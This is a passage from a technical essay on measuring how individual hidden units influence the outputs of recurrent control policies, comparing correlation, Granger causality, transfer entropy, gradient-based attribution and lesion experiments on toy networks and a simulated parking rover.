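where n is the number of steps, and a and b are the correlations of each signal with itself one step later. If a run has 300 steps and a and b are both 0.95, the formula gives about 15. Chance correlations then have a typical size of about 0.26, instead of the 0.06 that 300 independent samples would give. Faster sampling doesn't help once the recording has captured all the movement in the signal. Kennaway's unrelated smooth signals had a million samples each, yet their chance correlations varied as much as those from about 1,900 independent samples would.

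High correlations arise by chance more often within a single phase than over a whole run, because the series is shorter. *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics* computed correlations between neural activity and behaviour within single behavioural events. Many exceeded 0.9, but the researchers noted that values this high can also be common by chance in such short series. They estimated the chance rate by repeating the calculation with one signal shifted in time.

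When the experimenter generates one of the signals at random, the analyst can use the same random process to generate many alternative versions of it, then check whether the neuron matches the real version better than it matches the alternatives. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) tested several methods on simulated drifting signals and got the best results from this one, which it calls "pseudosessions". *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* used pseudosessions for the side on which a stimulus appeared, which didn't depend on the animal, but used other comparisons for variables that did, such as choices and wheel speed.

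The same distinction applies to a simulated policy. An engineer can generate new random pushes on the rover and use pseudosessions to test whether a unit tracks them. The turning command isn't random in this sense, because the policy produces it. For the command, the engineer can instead compare the unit's activity in one run with the turning command from another. If AVD matches the commands from other runs just as closely as the command from its own, the match reflects the usual order of the manoeuvre and gives no evidence of a link between the two signals within a run. The runs must also be independent. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* shows that tests can wrongly classify randomly drifting neurons as encoding an action's value when activity carries over from trial to trial, and a policy that keeps its memory between runs could produce the same error.

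### Strong connections make unconnected units look connected

Three units in a row are enough to show how feedback inside a network causes a different error. Unit 1 and unit 2 excite each other with strength g, and so do units 2 and 3. Units 1 and 3 have no connection. Each unit also leaks towards zero and receives its own random noise, of the same size for all three. For this linear network, the correlation between connected neighbours is g/√(1 − g²), and between the two unconnected ends it is g²/(1 − g²):

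| Connection strength g | Units 1 and 2 (connected) | Units 1 and 3 (unconnected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The wiring is the same in every row. With weak connections, the correlations clearly distinguish the connected pair from the unconnected one. With strong connections, activity circulates through the network so much that all three units move almost as one.

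An analyst who knew that the network was linear and that each unit had equal and independent noise could still recover the wiring by inverting the covariance matrix. The inverse has a zero in the entry for units 1 and 3 because unit 2 fully accounts for their correlation. This method works only if the analyst's model matches the network.

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied methods that infer connections between neurons from their activity. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they simulated a ring of neurons with a fixed pattern of connections and used a single parameter to scale the strength of all of them. When the connections were strong, a wide range of methods inferred links between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected.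 Das and Fiete found this bias even with unlimited data from every cell, so longer recordings would not fix it.

Strong connections can also cause errors in the estimates of weak ones. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) recovered the wiring of a weakly coupled simulated network. When the researchers added a few "command" neurons that strongly drove the rest, the network produced synchronised bursts, and the method no longer recovered even the weak connections. The parking circuit also has command neurons and many connections among its interneurons, so it may have the same problem.

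Engineers already know how an artificial policy is wired. But inferring a unit's influence from a recording, like inferring wiring, means reasoning from joint activity to cause. The simulations show how this reasoning fails, in a setting where researchers can check the answer.

Correlations between neurons can reveal direct connections under some conditions. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) show that direct connections produce faster peaks in the correlation between two neurons than indirect routes do, so the fastest fluctuations carry information about direct connections. They tested this on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons by recording 200 of them for 5.6 hours. Their theory requires a large network whose activity is statistically steady and not synchronised, with inputs that fluctuate independently from cell to cell. A circuit of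 eleven neurons that drives forward, turns left and turns right within one short run meets none of these conditions.

Das and Fiete instead suggest suppressing the network's activity with a simple external signal and recording it just afterwards, before the usual patterns return. In their simulations, simple correlations in these recordings could reveal the wiring better than sophisticated methods applied to normal activity. This is easy to do in a simulated policy, although it means intervening in the network as well as recording it.

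### Prediction as evidence of influence

The usual remedies for recorded data all use time order. Lagged correlation, for example, compares the unit now with the output some steps later. On the boat, comparing each error with the output a quarter of a cycle later gives a correlation of −1, which is correct because a positive error drives the output down. But comparing each output with the error a quarter of a cycle later gives an equally strong correlation of +1, which suggests that the output drives the error. The same problem occurs with an irregular disturbance. Because the error is proportional to the output's rate of change, the lagged correlations are equally strong in both directions and opposite in sign, as long as the disturbance is statistically steady. Lagged correlation can therefore reveal a hidden relationship here, but not its direction.

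Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, uses prediction instead. The analyst predicts the output's next value twice, first from the output's own past and then from its past together with the unit's past. The unit "Granger-causes" the output if adding its past improves the prediction. The standard measure is

G = ln (error variance without the unit / error variance with the unit)

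Granger causality usually assumes linear relationships. Transfer entropy makes the same comparison with uncertainty in place of squared error:

TE = H(next output | past output) − H(next output | past output, past unit)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a value remains once other values are known. Transfer entropy can detect nonlinear influences but usually needs much more data. If all the signals follow a joint normal distribution, G is exactly twice TE, so the two measures agree.

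In small time steps of length Δ, the camera mount follows the rule o(n+1) = o(n) − kΔp(n). If the boat rocks irregularly, the output's past alone allows only a guess at the next output, but adding the error p(n) determines it exactly. Both measures then correctly detect that p influences o, provided the sampling is fast enough. Kennaway shows that if the samples are further apart than the time over which each signal stays correlated with itself, a signal and its rate of change become almost independent, and no measure can recover the link.

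Perfectly regular rocking defeats both measures. A sine wave obeys

o(n+1) = 2 cos(wΔ) o(n) − o(n−1)

so two past outputs predict the next one perfectly, and the error has nothing to add. Granger causality and transfer entropy are then both zero for the only cause of the output. The parking rover's simulation had no randomness, so an analyst would need to vary the starting positions or add random pushes before relying on either measure.

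The result also depends on which signals the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out p, the boat's tilt improves the prediction and looks like a direct cause, but it adds nothing when p is in both predictions. Including signals like p is easier for a policy than for a brain, because a simulator can record every unit and every quantity in the environment. This correction still can't separate exact copies, such as the three units of the toy network, because once one of them is in the prediction, the other two can't improve it.

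Anil Seth has applied Granger causality to simulated agents with artificially evolved neural networks, which is close to the use considered here. The method is attractive because it describes an intact network while the agent behaves. Other methods are still needed to check whether the influences it finds are the ones that matter for behaviour.

Strong recurrence remains a problem. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) builds on earlier findings that network-wide bursts badly impair transfer entropy estimates. It applied a version of transfer entropy to simulated neurons with known wiring, and warns that the inferred connections can change with the activity even when the wiring stays the same. So if transfer entropy from AVD to RGT is higher in right turns than in left turns, AVD's role may have changed, or the circuit may only have moved into a state in which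 the estimate behaves differently.

| Source of error | Lagged correlation | Granger causality | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay within the loop | finds the link but not its direction | works if disturbances are irregular | works if disturbances are irregular |
| Slow signals that match by chance | no help, and trying many lags makes it worse | reduces it by using the output's own past | reduces it, but needs long recordings |
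| Recorded shared driver | no help | works if the driver is in the model, except for exact copies | same |
| Unrecorded shared driver | no help | no help | no help |
| Strong recurrence | no help | unreliable if the model is wrong | depends on the state of the network |

### Treating policy and environment as one system

Another approach is to study the loop as a whole instead of assigning causes to separate signals. Randall Beer has long analysed small evolved networks and the simulated bodies they control as a single dynamical system, whose state includes both the hidden units and the environment. The analyst examines how that state changes over time, for example whether it settles at a fixed point or into a repeating cycle, and whether it returns there after a disturbance.

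Li and colleagues applied this approach to modern policies in February 2026. They trained three kinds of recurrent network: plain recurrent networks (RNNs); gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of their old state to keep; and Mamba, a newer design based on state-space models. The tasks were the maze and several arcade-style games from the Procgen collection. They trained the networks with either evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights, or PPO, which follows gradients. Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times in a row. The environment reset after each successful attempt, but the agent kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the layout.

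Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state traced the same loop on each attempt, with the start and end of a loop differing by only about 0.00001. To test the recovery from disturbances mentioned earlier, the team added random noise to the hidden state at one step without changing the weights. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, the state could wander for much longer than in the other tasks, which the team attributes to moving enemies and prey that the agent doesn't fully control. The team says the stream of observations was otherwise unchanged in the noise test. If that means they replayed the same observations, the test shows that the effect of a disturbance on the hidden state fades under fixed input, which is a weaker result than recovery in a closed loop. They also show an example of recovery after a disturbance to the environment.

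They measured the attraction with a Lyapunov indicator, which tracks the distance δ between a run and a copy that starts from a very slightly different state:

λ = 1/(K − 1) × the sum of log(δ(next step)/δ(this step)) over K steps

A negative λ means the two runs converge, and a positive one means they drift apart. Over the K = 1,000 steps the team used, an average λ of −0.01 per step would shrink the distance between the runs to about 1/22,000 of its starting value. The values were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for untrained ones. The plotted distributions cover GRU and Mamba policies in the maze and the game Jumper.

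The team tested whether repeatedly resetting the environment would make any network repeat itself. They took the observations from one loop and played them repeatedly to a policy started from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of the states settled into stable cycles, but most of those cycles produced the wrong actions. In a closed loop, those actions would have changed the observations and broken the cycle. An open-loop test can therefore produce a pattern of activity that is stable under replayed inputs but never occurs when the policy is in control.

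The analysis provides much less evidence about individual units. In one experiment, the team kept only the combinations of hidden units most closely related to the agent's path and randomised the rest. The agent still used the implanted memory to settle on a good route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. This is causal evidence about directions in the space of hidden activity, each of which can involve many units.

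### Phase as position on a cycle

An attracting cycle does offer a way to define phases without drawing them by hand. If the cycle takes T steps, the state at step j has the phase

θ = 360° × j/T

Phase gives a state's position in a repeating cycle as an angle, so step 12 of a 50-step cycle has a phase of 86.4°. A state near the cycle has the same phase as the point on the cycle it eventually moves in step with. An analyst can then compare two runs at the same phase, even if a disturbance has delayed one of them, and can average a unit's contribution over many laps.

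To call a phase of 86.4° "the right turn", the analyst still needs a rule for dividing the circle, such as starting a new section wherever the action changes. The method also needs a cycle. Li and colleagues studied tasks that repeat and leave open what happens in other tasks. The parking rover stops at the end of its run, so it would have a cycle only if someone returned it to the start each time and let it keep its hidden state.

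A well-defined phase doesn't make co-movement a better measure of influence either. The camera mount has an attracting cycle, since the gap between two copies with the same disturbance but different starting outputs shrinks as e^(−kt). The output's peaks and zeros divide that cycle into quarters, and the slope method labels the error alternately positive and negative from one quarter to the next, although the error's direct effect on the motor's speed is −k throughout.

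## Calculating contributions from the network's equations

We can find −k from the camera mount's equation without recording anything. A trained policy also has equations, and its designers know every weight in them. An analyst can therefore calculate how much each unit pushed the output up or down, and needs a recording only for the values to put into the equations.

### Dividing a motor neuron's change into currents

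In the parking circuit, each neuron's potential V follows a membrane equation, which Hasani and colleagues write as a sum of currents divided by the neuron's capacitance C:

dV/dt = (leak current + synaptic currents) / C

The capacitance sets how much current it takes to change the potential. Each current pulls V towards some other potential:

- leak: w(E − V), where E is the neuron's resting potential
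- electrical synapse: w(Vj − V), where Vj is the potential of the neuron on the other side
- chemical synapse: w g (E − V), where E is a fixed potential, high for an excitatory synapse and low for an inhibitory one

Here w is a conductance, the strength of the connection when fully open. The factor g, between 0 and 1, is how far a chemical synapse is open, and it depends on the sending neuron:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(Vj − m)))

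The synapse is half open when the sender is at m, and s sets how steeply it opens.

Suppose a motor neuron at −50 millivolts has a capacitance of 0.1 farads, a leak and two chemical synapses, both half open:

| Source | Conductance | Pulls towards | Current | Share of the rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 S | −70 mV | −20 mA | −200 mV/s |
| Excitatory synapse | 2 S, half open | 0 mV | +50 mA | +500 mV/s |
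| Inhibitory synapse | 1 S, half open | −90 mV | −20 mA | −200 mV/s |
| Total | | | +10 mA | +100 mV/s |

The shares add up exactly to the rate at which the potential is rising, 100 millivolts per second. Subtracting a synapse's share from this total gives the rate if that synapse closed at this instant. Without the excitatory current, the potential would fall at 400 millivolts per second. A neuron whose potential rises and falls with the motor neuron's, but which has no synapse onto it, gets a share of zero.

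To split the change in a neuron's potential over a whole phase among its currents, we can add up each current over time and divide by C. These shares add up to the recorded change only if we use the currents as the simulator calculated them. The rover team's simulator combines explicit Euler steps, which use a neuron's potential before the step, with implicit Euler steps, which use its potential after the step. Confusing the two leaves a small error.

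Current shares need careful interpretation even when the arithmetic is exact. They depend on the receiving neuron as well as the sender. If the motor neuron rises to −20 millivolts, the excitatory current drops from 50 to 20 milliamps, although the sender hasn't changed. The shares also accumulate while the potential stays constant. To hold the neuron at −30 millivolts, the synapses have to supply 40 milliamps to offset the leak, which over ten seconds adds up to shares of +4,000 and −4,000 millivolts.

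The more serious limit is that currents identify only a neuron's immediate inputs. In the parking circuit, the right-turn neuron RGT receives a synapse from AVA and has its own leak, so its currents identify AVA as the source of its input in every phase, whatever the sensors and the other interneurons are doing.

### Dividing a change in the output

Many policies calculate the output directly from all the hidden units, as in a(t) = g(h(t)). For an output y of this kind, the chain rule divides the rate of change among the units:

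dy/dt = sum over units i of (∂y/∂h_i)(dh_i/dt)

Each term is the output's sensitivity to a unit times the speed at which the unit is changing. Integrating over a phase gives

change in y = sum over units i of ∫ (∂y/∂h_i)(dh_i/dt) dt

and each integral is one unit's share of the change. If the output also reads the observation directly, the observation needs a term of its own.

When the output is a weighted sum, a unit's share is its weight times the change in its activity. In the toy network, where the output is 2A − C, the reading climbs from 0 to 3. Unit A's share is 6, B's is 0 and C's is −3, which add up to the output's change of 3. When the reading then falls from 3 to 1, A's share is −4 and C's is +2. C's share is positive because C lowers the output by less than before.

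The formula shows which units changed the output during the phase, so a unit that stays constant gets no share, even if it is sustaining the turning command. To find which units account for the output's present level, the analyst needs a reference level for comparison.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

*Integrated gradients*, the attribution method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses a reference called a baseline, such as a black image for an image classifier. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, and averages the sensitivity along the way:

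share of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line

The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* extends the idea to hidden units. As the input moves along the line, each hidden unit u changes. The unit's conductance is the sum of its small changes, each multiplied by the sensitivity of F to u at that point. The conductances of all the units in one layer also add up to F(x) − F(x′). The paper's original calculation was slow. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) found a faster one by proving that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the hidden units take. That path is usually curved even though the input moves in a straight line.

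The formula for a phase has the same form. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) defines integrated gradients along any curve between two points and includes a version for intermediate layers. For a controller, the curve is the path the hidden state takes from the start of the phase to the end. The analyst doesn't have to invent a baseline, and the policy reached every recorded state along the curve. With an invented baseline, the inputs may be unlike anything the network met in training, such as a rover with all its sensors at zero or a half-blended image.

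### Why the shares depend on the path

Suppose the output is y = ab, and that during a phase a goes from 1 to 3 while b goes from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 6. How much of the increase belongs to a depends on which unit moved when:

| Order of movement | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|
| both together, at steady rates | 3 | 2 |
| a first, then b | 2 | 3 |
| b first, then a | 4 | 1 |

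If a moves first, b is still 1, so each unit increase in a adds only 1 to the output. By the time b moves, a is 3. Every row has the same starting point, end point and total of 5.

Products like this are common in controllers. A gated recurrent unit multiplies stored activity by a gate, and the membrane equation multiplies a synapse's conductance by the difference between two potentials. For a weighted sum, the sensitivities are constant, so the contributions don't depend on the path.

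*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues for the straight line because it always gives equal shares to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves that each of four other sets of conditions singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. The choice is still partly a matter of taste. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. The straight line gives the whole change to the first input, while Shapley values, which average over both orders of changing the inputs one at a time, give half to each.

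Calculating contributions along a run's own path can give unequal shares to units that play the same role in the output. If a and b both go from 1 to 2 and a moves first, a gets 1 and b gets 2, although swapping them would leave the output unchanged. This is acceptable if the aim is to describe how a particular run unfolded, but another run with the same start and end may give different shares.

Cycles make the problem worse. Suppose a rises from 1 to 3, b rises from 1 to 2, a falls back to 1, and then b falls back to 1. The output ends where it began, but a's share is 2 − 4 = −2 and b's is 3 − 1 = +2. After ten laps the shares are −20 and +20. Analysts who study policies that repeat a loop, like those of Li and colleagues, should report shares for sections of the lap, because a total over many laps can be large even when the output has no net change.

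The analyst must also choose where in each time step to evaluate the sensitivities. If a and b jump from their first values to their last in a single step, multiplying each jump by the sensitivity before the step gives shares of 2 and 1, which add up to less than the true change of 5. Sensitivities from after the step give 4 and 3, which add up to more. Sensitivities from the midpoint give 3 and 2, and this method is exact for a product. For other functions, the analyst can divide each step into smaller ones and check that the shares add up to the recorded change. This check can reveal inaccurate integration, but it can't show that the path was sensible, since every row of the table passes.

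### Following an effect through later steps

The phase formula is unhelpful when the output is computed only from the motor neurons, as the rover's is, because it assigns the whole change in the turning command to RGT and LFT. To include the interneurons, we have to follow their effects over time.

Consider an interneuron u that receives a sensor reading s and drives a motor neuron m:

u(t+1) = 0.5 u(t) + s(t)

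m(t+1) = 0.8 m(t) + 0.5 u(t)

The output is m. It doesn't depend on u at the same step, but it does one step later. In a larger network, the sensitivities of all the units at one step to all the units at the step before form a matrix called the Jacobian, J(t) = ∂h(t+1)/∂h(t). Multiplying Jacobians gives the effect over k steps:

dy(t+k)/dh(t) = (∂y/∂h) J(t+k−1) … J(t+1) J(t)

Software for training recurrent networks already does this calculation using backpropagation through time, which works backwards from the output. A single pass gives the sensitivity of one output to every unit at every earlier step.

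For the small network, raising u by 1 at a single step has these effects on m:

| Steps later | Through that step's connection only | Through all routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.320 | 0.645 |
| 4 | 0.256 | 0.579 |

The middle column shows the direct effect, in which m receives 0.5 at once and then loses a fifth of it per step. The last column shows the total effect, which also counts the part of the increase that stays in u and reaches m later. The total effect therefore peaks after two steps and fades more slowly.

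### Which shares can be added

With the sensor reading held at 0.5, the interneuron settles at 1 and the motor neuron at 2.5. The interneuron's direct contributions from all earlier steps (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.32 + ...) add up to exactly 2.5. Its total effects add up to 5, twice the true value. Half of the interneuron's activity at each step is left over from the step before, so adding total effects counts the same activity repeatedly.

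Adding the shares of different units can cause the same error. Only the sensor drives this network, so its total share of m is also 2.5. The sensor's share and the interneuron's share are each correct, but they overlap because the interneuron passes on what the sensor supplies. Their sum is 5, twice m's actual potential. In the rover, AVA's share of the right turn likewise includes whatever the heading sensor ALM contributed through AVA.

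Shares add up to the change in output only over a set that every route to the output crosses once. Each layer of a feedforward network is such a set, so completeness holds for each layer separately. In a recurrent network, the set can be all the hidden units at one step plus every later observation. A report on the rover could list the sensors' shares in one table and the interneurons' in another, with a warning not to add shares across the tables.

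An analyst separates direct from total effects by excluding certain routes from the calculation. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies how language models handle grammar, scores neurons in one block of the network while ignoring routes through the other blocks of the same kind. Its finding that the circuit becomes sparse held when the scoring included those routes. The choice may matter more for a recurrent controller, since the total effect in the small network is already twice the direct effect after three steps.

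### Flat regions and long products

Sensitivities are misleading when a unit is saturated, meaning it is on a flat part of its response. Conductance avoids this problem if its path crosses the sloping region. In the earlier example of 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a path from 0 to 2 gives x a share of 1, although the sensitivity at 2 is zero.

A run may not pass through that region. If RGT stays above −20 millivolts for a whole phase, its command stays at the maximum and every unit's share is zero, even if AVA alone keeps the rover turning. Starting the phase before RGT reaches −20 millivolts would make AVA's share nonzero.

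Synapses also saturate. A chemical synapse's sensitivity to its sender is proportional to g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when the synapse is half open and about 0.01 when it is 99% open. In the first example, opening the excitatory synapse that far would raise its current from 50 to 99 milliamps and cut its sensitivity to about a twenty-fifth. The current predicts the effect of closing the synapse but not the effect of a small change in the sender, which depends on the sensitivity.

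Over many steps, the product of Jacobians tends to shrink or grow exponentially. After 100 steps, an effect multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 becomes nearly 14,000 times as large. A tiny product can be correct. Li and colleagues' trained policies mostly returned to their cycles after a disturbance, so the effect of a small nudge did fade. But a large disturbance, such as silencing a unit, could push the policy into a different cycle, and a near-zero sensitivity can't be used to predict this. A huge product is correct only for nudges too small to matter, because real activity soon reaches a flat region.

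It therefore helps to plot each unit's effect against delay. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) plots how strongly each step's input contributes to the final hidden state. A similar plot for a hidden unit would show whether its score comes from the last few steps or depends on a long product, which is less reliable.

### The route through the environment

Backpropagation through a policy treats the observations as fixed, so it leaves out any effect that a small change to a unit has on later observations.

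The camera mount's rule, o(n+1) = o(n) − kΔp(n), shows how much this can matter. The measured tilt p includes o, so each step multiplies a nudge to o by 1 − kΔ. With k = 10 and steps of 0.01 seconds, that factor is 0.9, and only about 0.5% of the nudge remains after 50 steps. If we use the controller's equation alone and treat p as fixed, the nudge never decays, so the calculated sensitivity after 50 steps is about 200 times too large.

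An analyst can include the missing route by adding the environment's variables, such as the rover's position and heading, to the state. The Jacobian then also covers how actions move the robot and how its position changes the sensor readings. This requires a differentiable simulator, and collisions can create jumps where no derivative exists. For a small circuit, it may be simpler to nudge a neuron, run the simulation again and measure the difference. Nudging each of the rover's nine sensory neurons and interneurons at each of 320 steps takes 2,880 extra runs, far fewer than the 20,000 search iterations the team allowed for training.

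A different approach scores a unit by the outcome of the whole run. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) adapts the policy gradient, a standard training method, to hidden activity:

effect of h on the expected return = average over runs of (return × d log π/dh)

The return is the run's total score, and π is the probability that the policy takes the actions it took. For example, suppose a policy turns right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), and a right turn scores 1 and a left turn 0. The formula gives p(1 − p), which equals the slope of the expected score with respect to h. At h = 0, it is 0.25. The method doesn't need to differentiate the environment, because the returns already reflect what the actions led to.

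The paper applies the method to reasoning in language models. To use it on the rover, an analyst would have to add randomness to the circuit's actions and average over many runs. The result would show whether a unit helped the rover park, not whether it raised the turning command.

### How well the calculations predict experiments

Researchers have tested these calculations on several kinds of network, usually by removing or replacing components and checking whether the scores predicted the effects. None of the tests described here involved scoring the hidden units of a recurrent controller in a closed loop.

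In the filter-removal experiment described earlier, *How Important Is a Neuron?* found a correlation of 0.79 between conductance and the drop in the score. Removing an average of 3.7 of the top filters changed the prediction. The experiment tested only the ten filters with the highest conductance for each of 100 images, so it doesn't show whether conductance overlooked important filters. Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients to find groups of hidden channels that act together. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced a classifier's accuracy on black widow spiders but had little effect on other classes. They also calculated how much units resembling interneurons contributed at each moment in models of the retina, which is closer to what an analyst of a controller wants. They offer the retina results as hypotheses for experiments on real neurons.

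Those networks have no feedback, but *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested attribution on a recurrent model of the fly's visual system. The model is wired according to anatomical maps and estimates motion in a video. It has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type of cell to another. Dhawan replaced the current in each class in turn with an average from other videos, then compared the effects with scores that multiply a connection's sensitivity by a change in its current.

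Scores calculated for the change from the actual current to the replacement average had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects. For scores calculated for the change from the actual current to zero, the correlation was only 0.126. These mismatched scores still separated important connections from unimportant ones well (0.933, against 0.970 for the matched scores, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A mismatched score may therefore be good enough to draw up a shortlist, but its ranking is of little use. The current shares in the membrane equation use zero current as their reference, so they are better suited to predicting the effect of closing a synapse than the effect of holding it at its average.

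Depth causes a separate problem. A run of 300 steps, unrolled in time, is like a network with 300 layers, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that integrated gradients is noisy in deep networks and takes a lot of computation to calculate accurately. The paper compares it with RelP, which treats each nonlinear operation as a fixed multiplier and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply, to prevent double counting. For y = ab with a = 3 and b = 2, activity times sensitivity gives each factor 6, or 12 in total for an output of 6, whereas RelP gives each factor 3.

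On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP reproduced nearly all of a language model's behaviour with the other neurons' activity replaced by averages. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all comparisons and needed one backward pass instead of ten. However, a controller's outputs affect its later inputs during a run, which doesn't happen within a single language model prediction, so these comparisons don't show which method would work better for a controller.

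Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, studied recurrent controllers but scored past observations rather than hidden units. They calculated how sensitive a policy's actions were to each earlier observation and summarised the result as a temporal range, the average number of steps back weighted by sensitivity. For GRU policies balancing a pole on a cart, the range rose from 1.9 steps to 4.4 when they hid some of the measurements, and to 9.8 when they also added noise. They then let each policy see only a window of its most recent observations, and performance generally recovered once the window was longer than the measured range.

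Results were less encouraging on tasks with a known answer. When the task was to repeat the observation from one step earlier, the GRU policy scored 0.98 out of 1 and needed a window of only two observations to do its best, but its measured range was 8.4 steps.

Some of that error probably comes from the formula, which averages an observation's influence over all the later outputs in a window but measures the observation's age from the end of the window. For a policy that copies the previous observation at every step, the formula gives a range of 7.7 steps in a 32-step window, when the right answer is 1. Measuring each observation's age from the output it affects would give 1. The same applies to scores for hidden units, so an analyst who averages AVA's effect over a whole right turn should first measure each delay from the command that AVA changed.

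## Removing or replacing units: lesions and Shapley values

An experimenter can use equations to predict the effect of removing a unit, or measure it directly with a lesion experiment, which runs the network with the unit silenced or its activity replaced. The name comes from studies of behaviour after brain damage. The measured outcome could be the turning command at one step, the rover's final position, or the score for the whole run.

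In a simulated policy, an experimenter can lesion any unit at any step, then restore it and repeat the run. They have to decide what replaces the unit's activity, how long the lesion lasts, and whether the environment responds to the policy's changed output. These decisions can completely change how much effect is attributed to the unit.

### What replaces the unit

Suppose a hidden unit adds its activity directly to the rover's right-turn command. Its activity is 2 throughout the left turn and 6 throughout the right turn, and the turns are equally long. Replacing the activity during the right turn gives these results:

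| Replacement value | Fall in the command | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | everything the unit supplies |
| Its average over both turns (4) | 2 | its departure from its usual level |
| Its value in the left turn (2) | 4 | the difference between the two turns |
| Its value in another run's right turn (6) | 0 | anything specific to this run |

All four numbers are correct. The last one means only that the unit does the same thing in both right turns, not that it is idle.

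Zero isn't always a neutral value. The rover's sensory neurons range from −70 to −20 millivolts, so setting one of its interneurons to 0 millivolts would probably open that neuron's chemical synapses almost fully instead of silencing it. Holding the neuron at its resting potential is better, but the neuron would still affect its neighbours through electrical synapses. Cutting its outgoing connections removes this influence too. Averages can also be unrealistic, since a unit that is always at either 0 or 10 and averages 5 never takes that value.

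### How long the lesion lasts

A lesion that lasts the whole run shows whether the policy can do the task without the unit, but it is a poor way to study one phase of the run. AVB drives forward motion and left turns, so a rover without AVB might never reach the place where it should turn right. The missing right turn would then result from AVB's role earlier in the run.

To study the right turn itself, the experimenter can save the simulation's state as the turn begins, restart from there with the unit lesioned, and restore the unit when the turn ends. The saved state must include the hidden state as well as the rover's position and heading.

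### Replay or rerun

In a replay, the lesioned network receives the observations recorded in the intact run, regardless of the actions it outputs. In a rerun, the environment responds to those actions, so the observations change too.

Imagine a rover that has to turn right by 80 degrees. Two units, A and B, each command a turn of a quarter of the remaining angle, so together they halve that angle at each step. Silencing A from the start gives these turns, in degrees:

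| Step | Intact | A silenced, replay | A silenced, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Total after many steps | 80 | 40 | 80 |

In the replay, A supplied half of every command, given the readings the rover received. In the rerun without A, the remaining angle shrinks more slowly, which keeps B more active, and from the third step the lesioned rover turns faster than the intact one. Looking only at step 4 of the rerun would suggest that A held the turn back. The lesioned rover eventually completes the turn.

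A replay can also fix the other hidden units at their recorded activity, which isolates the lesioned unit's direct effect on the output. If only the observations are fixed, the replay measures the unit's total effect within the network. A rerun also includes the unit's effect through the environment. Long replays become unrealistic because the recorded observations no longer match the network's commands. In this example, the observations show the rover completing its turn while the lesioned network commands only half of it.

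If the environment or policy is random, a rerun also differs from the original by chance. The experimenter can use the same random numbers in both runs, or average over many runs.

### Lesions in balancing and walking policies

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, lesioned policies trained on three balancing and swing-up tasks. Each policy had two hidden layers, of 400 and 300 units, and no memory. They held groups of neighbouring units at zero for a whole episode while the environment responded to the resulting actions.

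In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, silencing 30% of the first layer had no effect, and silencing groups of up to half the layer generally had none either. In the tasks where the pole or pendulum first had to swing up, most first-layer lesions of 30% lowered the score, but a few raised it. When the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, silencing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made it fail, while silencing almost all the other groups of twenty had little effect.

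Meyes and colleagues suggest that a harmless lesion removes either spare units or units whose information other units duplicate. Their results don't show which explanation is right. The lesions also don't identify single units, because the numbering of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. A lesion of units 100 to 119 might remove one essential unit and nineteen idle ones.

Recurrent policies allow briefer interventions. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) disturbed a policy's 256-value memory while a simulated four-legged robot walked. They compared a robust version, which reliably recovered from sideways pushes of about three times the robot's weight, with a more fragile one. The fragile robot kept walking when they set its whole memory to zero, and they concluded that it relied more on its sensors and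 less on its memory.

They also nudged the memory along the combinations of units that varied most during walking. A nudge in the direction the activity was already moving shifted the timing of the gait. The same nudge at a later step, when the activity was moving at right angles to it, had almost no effect. The activity returned to normal within half a gait cycle. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend on the exact step, even within one phase. These nudges moved many units at once, so they don't give a score for any single unit. Rush and colleagues mention an earlier virtual-rodent study that inactivated units or gave them activity from other behaviours, which is closer to lesioning single units.

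### Why removing one unit at a time fails

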